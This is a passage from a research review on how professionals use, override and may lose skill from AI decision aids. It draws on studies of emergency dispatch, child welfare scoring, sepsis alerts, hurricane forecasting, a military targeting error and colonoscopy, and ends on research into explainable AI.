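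In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital that used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. The AI's results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which made radiologists in all three departments less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer made the effort to relate the AI's results to their own findings, and they regularly took the results into account in their final judgements. Radiologists in the other two departments in practice decided without the AI.

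The study concerns an earlier generation of imaging tools, and it describes how radiologists used advice but not whether their diagnoses improved. Still, it suggests that experts may ignore opaque advice because checking it takes work, not only because they are overconfident. The doctors in the ear study spent only seconds on each image, so they had little time to check advice this way.

*From Reliability to Fit*, which discusses military AI, notes that operators can at least in principle verify whether a system has correctly identified an enemy vehicle. The output of language models that help to analyse intelligence or plan an operation is harder to check. There is no single fact to compare a plan with, and commanders who follow it never see how the alternatives would have turned out.

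These checks take time. Four of the emergency medical clinicians thought using AI in the field could take too long, especially if they had to check its answers against another source. A military user described a system that supplied all the information needed to understand why it had declared a contact hostile, but the user had to search through the parameters to find it. A ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool, because nobody understood how it produced its recommendations.

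People who expect to be short of time can do some of the checking beforehand. A team in signals intelligence decided to rely on its AI to detect that something was there, but not to identify it. Each operator then knew which outputs to act on without assessing them one by one. Such a rule needs revising when the system changes, and pilots of uncrewed aircraft said they would reset their trust after a software update.

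After several incidents, these pilots also began to learn the planned route in much more detail before take-off. This let them recognise at once when the aircraft left it and take over, even if they did not know why the software had gone wrong.

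## Records of AI advice in live operations

Practitioners can describe how they check advice, but researchers need records to find out how often practitioners follow it at work and what happens next. Such records exist for ambulance dispatch, child protection, hospital wards and hurricane forecasting. They seldom identify the most experienced staff, so researchers can learn more from them about how trained people use advice than about how additional expertise affects that use.

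### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops at home, the dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognise this from what the caller says, then explain how to do chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a model that processed calls in Copenhagen and updated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. For 16 months from September 2018, whenever the model identified a suspected arrest, a computer randomly displayed or suppressed an alert on the dispatcher's screen.

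Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of the confirmed arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. However, displaying the alerts did not significantly change what dispatchers did.

| Confirmed arrests that the model detected | Alert suppressed (336 calls) | Alert displayed (318 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
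| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |

One reason is that the model and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had detected, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 points. The observed gain was 2.6 points, which a trial of this size cannot distinguish from no gain or from a gain twice as large.

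The alerts saved little if any time, even though the model usually flagged a possible arrest before the dispatcher recognised it. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the same point. Those who saw it seem to have carried on questioning the caller until they were convinced.

This caution is understandable, because 82% of the alerts were false. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The extra ambulances might be justified, since early chest compressions can save a life. But it is hard for a dispatcher who has just seen several false alerts to make that decision, and the protocol left them free to ignore any alert. Blomberg and colleagues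 concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model needed to raise fewer false alarms.

The main results cover only real arrests, so they measure under-reliance and not over-reliance. Nor did the trial compare dispatchers by experience.

### Later dispatch systems

In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed research published up to August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial. They also describe a later analysis of the Copenhagen system's errors, in which 17.1% of alerts were correct, about the same as in the trial. Calls where the model missed a cardiac arrest often involved a misleading description of symptoms, a report that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. Any of these could mislead a dispatcher too, so dispatchers may be a poor backup on the calls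 where the model fails.

The other trial took place in two Swedish regions between 2021 and 2024. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when several non-urgent patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of these cases, the machine learning tool marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to whichever patient they thought needed it most. The researchers counted the choice as right if that patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst.

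| | No advice | Advice displayed | If dispatchers had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the patient the tool ranked highest | 54.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Chose the right patient | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% |

The task is hard. Accuracy improved from 62.5% to 68.3%, while a random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could change whether it is significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

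The overrides did not help. Dispatchers departed from the advice in 19% of situations, which account for the whole difference between 68.3% and 72.2%. In those situations, the tool's choice must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's. Dispatchers may sometimes have had a good reason that vital signs do not capture, such as severe pain, but they had already set aside situations where location or conditions at the scene should decide.

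The tool also showed its confidence, which could help dispatchers decide when to override it. Its mark was red when confidence was high and orange when it was low. The tool was right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but dispatchers followed both colours about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had accepted every red mark and continued to use their own judgement on the orange ones, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had always followed the tool.

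Still, the Swedish dispatchers seem to have used their tool far more than the Copenhagen dispatchers used theirs. They asked for the advice when they had a choice to make, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation and was usually wrong. Some Swedish dispatchers apparently wanted the advice enough to try again when they didn't get it. Dispatchers repeated 350 comparisons before sending an ambulance, and 200 of those had been assigned to the group without advice.

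### A fault in a child welfare score

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that computes a risk score from 1 to 20 using official records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and criminal history. The highest scores make investigation the default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override that default.

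For a time, a fault made the tool read some of these records as zero, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 57% of the reports for which the tool wrongly made investigation the default, compared with 66% of all the reports for which it made investigation the default. When the correct score would have made investigation the default, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

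They could do this because they had the caller's account and could open the county's records themselves to find the history that the tool had treated as zero. They also had time to look, and had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. The missing history was much like the professor's broken leg, in that it was a relevant fact the tool did not have.

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. If a worker forms a view from the call and the records and lets the score shift it slightly, the worker's decisions will match the correct score better than the displayed one, because the correct score summarises the same records. The workers did not ignore the tool, though. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports with the highest correct scores, up from 58% of comparable reports before. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered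 the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the records.

There is some evidence that these were good decisions. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. However, the agency itself decides whether to open a case, and nobody visited the families whose reports the workers had turned away.

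The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the tool should have calculated. It provides good evidence that people can make up for faulty data when they can see the real data. The fault could not provide evidence on the harder question of whether people can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a particular child.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis alerts resemble the warning system in the nurse example. Hospitals have used them on a large scale, but staff often ignore them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system.

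That figure alone does not show that staff were wrong. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a check of a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, which found that only 12% of its alerts were right. If the same share of this hospital's alerts were right, then of every 1,000 alerts, 120 were right and staff acknowledged 130. Those 130 could have included all 120 of the right ones, which would show very good judgement, or only about 16, which is what staff would get by picking at random. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the alerts staff acknowledged with the patients who had sepsis.

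Even a correct alert may give clinicians no new information. The Epic model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model had partly learned to detect when clinicians were already worried. A nurse who suspects sepsis and treats such an alert as independent evidence may be counting the same suspicion twice.

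The most encouraging evidence concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

This comparison cannot establish that responding quickly saved those lives. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that clinicians probably respond sooner when a patient is obviously unwell or when the ward has more staff. Obviously unwell patients are more likely to die, which could hide a benefit of quick responses, while better staffing could make quick responses look beneficial even if they aren't.

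Suppose, for example, that a quick response has no effect on mortality. Half of 1,000 patients are on well-staffed shifts, where 13% die and clinicians confirm 80% of alerts in time. The other half are on poorly staffed shifts, where 19% die and clinicians confirm 40% in time. Then 15% of the patients who get a quick response die, compared with 17.5% of the others. Staffing alone produces a gap of 2.5 percentage points, not much smaller than the one in the study.

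Random assignment avoids this problem. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% in the group without them. So alerts can make clinicians act faster. These figures don't measure how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics because of a false alert.

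These figures are averages over everyone who received the alerts, so they can't show whether a nurse with fifteen years' experience dismisses different alerts than a new colleague does, or whether any difference helps patients. The TREWS comparison also covers only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out the false alerts that an experienced nurse might be good at rejecting.

### Hurricane forecasts

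AI weather models have improved quickly enough to change how the US National Hurricane Center works. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the center's forecasters began using Google DeepMind's model in their official forecasts in 2025. By the end of that year's hurricane season, the model was among the best at predicting both the path and strength of storms.

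In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. One storm is weak evidence of a model's accuracy, but by then forecasters had more than a year of results to help them decide which model to trust.

Meszaros reports that Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the center, calls DeepMind's model by far the best-performing computer model yet. Lowry is comparing it with other models, not with the center's official forecasts, so his assessment does not show whether forecasters improve on the model's advice or make it worse. Scoring the model's predictions and the official forecasts for the same storms would show this. If the model did better on average, forecasters would gain by following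 it more closely.

A fair comparison would need many storms, but the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 did not form until October. It should also separate ordinary storms from major or unusual ones, where the forecasters' judgement may help more.

Forecasters are unusually well placed to learn how much to rely on a model. Their work meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, reliable cues and good feedback. A forecast specifies where a storm will be at a given time, and within five days the forecasters know where it went. Because the storm takes the same path whatever they decide, they can score rejected advice as easily as accepted advice, unlike the physicians in the drug experiment.

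Forecasters still get less feedback than the number of forecasts suggests. A week-long storm with a new forecast every six hours produces 28 forecasts, but if the model is wrong about the winds steering the storm, many of the 28 will share the same error. Forecasters may need several seasons to learn how a model performs on a rare kind of storm, and its developers may have replaced it by then.

### The strike on the school in Minab

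On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the deaths at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were using Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so public accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials, and these accounts differ on AI's role.

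In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Former military officials quoted by Air Force Times also blamed human analysts, for supplying Maven with out-of-date information. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform contained alerts. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to the newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

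Several of these accounts could be true at once. If the platform both presented the school as a target and warned that the intelligence was old, then people followed its wrong advice and rejected its right advice, and "over-reliance on AI" would describe only the first mistake.

Even a full official report might not settle how much the AI's advice mattered. Investigators would need to know what the same staff would have done with the same old intelligence and no AI. The crew of the Vincennes also mistook civilians for a military target, without any AI. Investigators would also need to know how often staff using Maven caught an outdated target in time, but a strike that nobody carried out seldom prompts an inquiry. The people who explain an accident may also have reasons to blame the software or to protect it.

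Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Routine checks on ordinary strikes would reveal more about reliance on AI than one investigation of a disaster. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second AI system will help only if it has newer information than the first.

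### Time, feedback and outside information

The settings differ in how much time people had, how they could find out whether the advice was right, and what information they could have that the system lacked.

| Setting | Time to decide | Feedback on the advice | Information the system lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest calls | Seconds to minutes | After an ambulance arrives | Little, as both heard the same call |
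| Swedish ambulance priorities | Minutes | After a crew examines the patients | The nurses' impressions of the callers |
| Child welfare reports | Enough to read the records | Only for families that staff investigated | The correct records, and the call itself |
| Sepsis alerts | Up to a few hours | Unclear, because treatment changes the outcome | How the patient looks and behaves |
| Hurricane paths | Hours | Within days, for every forecast | Other models and the forecasters' experience |
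| Targets in Iran | Reportedly very short | Slow, and still partly secret | Up-to-date images of the site |

Having more time does not seem to be enough for a good override. The Swedish dispatchers could confer with the nurses before overriding the tool, and typically took about a minute and a half to send the ambulance when they had its advice, but their overrides still made the results worse. The child welfare workers did better, probably because they could look up a relevant fact that the tool had missed. The nurses' impressions came from the same calls whose notes the tool had already analysed. The tasks and the definitions of a right answer differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that a good override needs information from outside the system.

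Feedback may also matter. Hurricane forecasters get the best feedback of anyone in the table, which should help them give a new model the weight its record justifies. In Sweden, the rate at which dispatchers followed the tool did not clearly change over nearly four years, but they had no routine scorecard like a forecaster's to show whether their overrides had been right.

Some of these systems already collect most of the data needed to study expertise directly. The Swedish tool stored its recommendations even when it didn't show them to dispatchers, and the researchers linked each decision to the patients' later vital signs. If they also recorded each dispatcher's experience and past accuracy, they could test whether the best dispatchers make better overrides or just override more often.

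## Studies of whether AI use weakens expert skill

The child welfare workers who made up for faulty risk scores had learned to read family records before the tool arrived. Nurses, radiologists and forecasters have also mostly built their skill by making judgements themselves and finding out whether they were right. If an AI makes those judgements first, experts may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) distinguishes this loss (deskilling) from two dangers for trainees, who may never learn the fundamentals (never-skilling) or may adopt the AI's errors (mis-skilling).

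### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation can weaken operators' skills in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the machine fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may no longer be good at running it. Taking over will probably also require more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

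Bainbridge thought that judgement would suffer as well as manual skill. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know its current state, so manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in suddenly cannot do this. Former manual operators monitored many of the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

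One remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and another was to have them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice at work.

The argument that AI use weakens skill is strongest for tasks that people stop doing altogether. People who receive AI advice often still do much of the task themselves, so it is less clear how much skill they will lose, or how fast.

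### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

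Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but its size is very uncertain. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

A commentary quoted by Scimex called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The random assignment of days allows a fair comparison between aided and unaided colonoscopies after the AI arrived, but it doesn't make the patients before and after comparable. *Brainrot* (2026) wrongly describes the study as though random assignment supported the finding.

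There are good reasons to think the earlier and later patients were not comparable. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for such differences.

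Doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each one spent inspecting the bowel. However, total workload may have grown less than these figures indicate, because screening had stopped. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause, since the first period began in September and the second ended in March.

The adenoma detection rate with AI switched on is also hard to explain by deskilling alone. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Their skill may have declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be due to chance.

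The rate fell much more among the five women endoscopists (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). The women did 27% of the later unaided colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their high starting rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would probably have fallen anyway.

Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in other measures. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, similar to the fall in the detection rate, though the estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large decline.

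Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The analysis includes 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist, though it excluded others they performed. A few dozen procedures would probably not erase a fifth of an ability built over decades. A doctor who is used to the AI marking polyps might search less carefully on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest reduced motivation and focus as an explanation, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI.

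### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. An odds ratio of 1 in the last row means no change.

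| | Polish endoscopists | Norwegian, experienced | Norwegian, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, afterwards against before (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The experienced doctors showed no clear loss. Three of the six found polyps more often than before and three less often, but the uncertainty interval is wide enough that their detection rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because three doctors with below-average rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between doctors removes almost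 all of the rise.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could therefore be right if AI makes doctors less attentive but the effect fades. Or the Polish doctors may have mainly missed small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

Okumura and colleagues (2025) spent three years studying a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in colonoscopies without AI, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement over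 three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggest that the AI distracted the Japanese doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. Part of their case seems to rest on how the percentages were calculated. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports that high-grade adenomas were 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without it, but the counts were 72 and 79 in groups of equal size. The percentages appear to be shares of all growths found, and the AI group had more small ones, which would lower its percentage. The difference in cancers, 16 with AI and 31 without it, is harder to dismiss. But patients were not randomly assigned, and the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a difference between the patients seems more likely than doctors overlooking cancers.

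Evidence from other medical work is more limited. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports deskilling among staff who plan radiation treatment with AI, based partly on an informal exercise in which a couple of them made a plan without it. Such an exercise can raise a concern, but showing a decline would require comparing the results with how well the same people planned before.

### Learning with AI from the start

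None of the colonoscopy studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI or work without it. Randomised experiments have been more common with learners, who were then tested without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam than students without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved performance during practice by 127% and did not detectably harm exam results.

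Brief use of AI can also reduce effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had an AI that would give the solution if asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used AI did worse on these and were less persistent. This happened within a single session, which fits the idea that unaided performance can drop because of lower effort as well as missing skill.

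An experiment on 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library comes closer to professional work. Fan reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. According to *Brainrot*, they were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, the skills they would need to find errors in AI-written code.

Other experiments had better results. In a proctored trial with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the AI write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*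 (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse afterwards. The same doubt applies to this finding, because participants asked for help more when it was cheaper but still chose whether to ask.

Studies of medical trainees are smaller. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. For sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, the rates were 12.5% and 7.1%.

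The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not assigned at random. Even if training made no difference, three doctors picked at random would be the best three or the worst three one time in ten. The AI-trained doctors also appear to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, although many of the inspection times were missing. They may have learned to recognise subtle lesions, or just to look longer. Either would help patients, but only the first would mean they had learned the cues experts use.

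*Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes an older study of eight radiology residents whose accuracy on chest X-rays rose from 81% to 86% with AI, then returned to its starting level without it. The residents seem to have given better answers with AI without learning to find them on their own. Results have been better when AI was used more deliberately for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound images. Those taught with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by experts and 38 for those who studied alone. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, since each group had only about four residents.

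Test scores cannot show which cues a trainee has learned. Researchers could identify these cues with the interview methods Militello used with nurses. They could also test trainees on unusual cases, where someone who has learned only the AI's typical answers should do badly.

### When lost skill matters

Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the task. An endoscopist who can rely on the AI to spot polyps might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel for the camera. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong, for example by scheduling regular work without it.

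There is also good evidence that AI can help doctors at all skill levels while it is on. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities, where 42 of the facilities had been chosen at random to receive AI. Because the comparison came from separate facilities, the benefit is less likely to be explained by doctors having become worse at working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that this partly explained AI's good results in earlier trials.

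The harm from lost skill depends on how often the AI is unavailable. Suppose a group of patients has 1,000 adenomas, and a doctor working alone finds 750. The AI marks 900, the doctor accepts them all, and the doctor also finds half of the 100 it misses, making 950. If the doctor then loses a fifth of their ability to find adenomas, the total without AI falls from 750 to 600, but the total with AI falls only from 950 to 940. Patients would still do better on average than if the AI had never been introduced, unless it was unavailable for more than about 56% of colonoscopies.

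A more accurate AI would make the loss of skill matter even less on average. But the AI also missed all ten of the additional adenomas that the doctors missed, and those are the cases in which a hospital relies on the doctor. In work where a single missed error can kill many people, a small average loss could be unacceptable.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign whole centres to use AI all the time, to use it with regular AI-free days, or to work without it. It would follow doctors for several years, testing them before AI is introduced and at intervals afterwards. It would need many doctors, because thousands of patients cannot make up for having only six or 19 doctors. The US veterans' study included more than 800 endoscopists, so a trial of this size is possible.

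As well as treating patients, all the doctors in the study should review the same recorded colonoscopies, with biopsies to establish the right answers. This would remove the problem of changing case mix. Some centres should also withdraw the AI for a few months. If detection recovered within days, inattention would be the more likely cause of the decline, while a slow recovery would suggest that doctors had to relearn something. Researchers could assign some trainees to start with AI and others to do their first few hundred procedures without it. Fan also proposes varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints or feedback.

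The recordings should include growths that the AI misses and harmless tissue that it marks by mistake, and doctors should review some of the recordings with the AI on. A doctor who finds every adenoma when working alone might still stop searching once the AI has marked one, and a test without AI would not reveal this.

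## Tests of explanations, training and interfaces meant to support experts

A doctor may stop searching for growths once an AI has marked one. Researchers who draw on NDM think designers encourage this by giving experts a finished answer. They propose explanations that help people work out how a system behaves, training in where it fails, and displays that show evidence instead of a recommendation. Research on these ideas shows more about how people respond to them than about whether experts make better decisions as a result.

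### Explanations that people build for themselves

In the late 2010s DARPA began a programme to make AI systems explain themselves. In its early model of explanation, the system produces an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and performance improves. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, call this "spoon feeding". They cite research in which learners understood complex devices better when they explained the devices to themselves, and argue that the user of an AI system has to do the same. A good explanation therefore gives the user material for making sense of the machine.

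They rank explanations on seven levels by how well each one supports that work. The table applies the levels to a sepsis alert, using invented examples.

| Level | What the system offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features | What it looked at | A fast pulse and rapid breathing raised the score |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Past patients with sepsis whom it flagged |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Past patients it flagged who had no infection |
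| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | The rule that combines pulse, breathing and blood results |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | Alcohol withdrawal also speeds up the pulse |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change the case and see what happens | The nurse enters a normal pulse and the score drops |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way for user and system to correct each other | The nurse reports that an explanation was no use, and later ones improve |

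Seeing only a system's features and successes can lead people to trust it without giving them any reason to doubt it. A nurse who has seen only correct alerts might believe that the system detects infection. One false alert about a patient whose pulse is fast because of alcohol withdrawal would show that the system responds to a fast pulse, whatever the cause.

Hoffman and colleagues scored 34 systems from the research literature, giving each the score of the highest level it reached. Many offered only features, such as a heat map laid over a photograph, and two reached Level 7. None scored 5, because the one system that diagnosed its own failures, which is Level 5, also allowed exploration and so scored higher. Under this rule, a system can score 6 by letting users change an input, without ever showing them a case it got wrong. An expert who has to decide when to override a system might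 learn more from one that scored 3.

The scoring involved a lot of judgement. Two raters at first agreed on only about half of the systems, and the team reached full agreement by discussing the rest and rewriting the definitions. Some scores still look odd. For example, two image-recognition systems displayed heat maps alongside similar images and let users mark wrong results, yet one scored 6 and the other 7.

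A high score also does not show that an explanation helps anyone. Hoffman and colleagues suggest using the levels to compare explanations in experiments, which would be the right test, but only 11 of the 165 reports in their initial search gave methods and results from studies with people. The nursing experiment tested something close to Level 1 by marking the relevant data on the screen, and the marks did little to protect participants from misleading predictions.

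Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and found that the explanations they needed depended on what they were doing at the time. Someone who has to justify a system to other people, for example, needs to understand it differently from someone who only has to use it. All but two of the professionals had worked in more than one role, and the study found that developers, users and regulators each need their own kind of explanation only to a limited extent, although many writers have assumed they do.

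The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They also wanted access to engineers or vendors they trusted. But only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that some preferred to "dive in and play with the system". That is a reasonable way to learn when the system is safe to experiment with, but experimenting with a live sepsis alert would be unsafe.

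These interviews are better evidence about people who build, buy and manage AI than about people who use it under pressure. Four interviewees described themselves as end users, but all four mainly did other work at the time of the interviews.

### Teaching people where a system fails

An explanation attached to each piece of advice takes time to read, but training can let people do some of that work when they are less busy. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, developed a cognitive tutorial that teaches people rules about how an AI system behaves. The learner studies a card that states and illustrates a rule, practises with feedback, and then takes a test.

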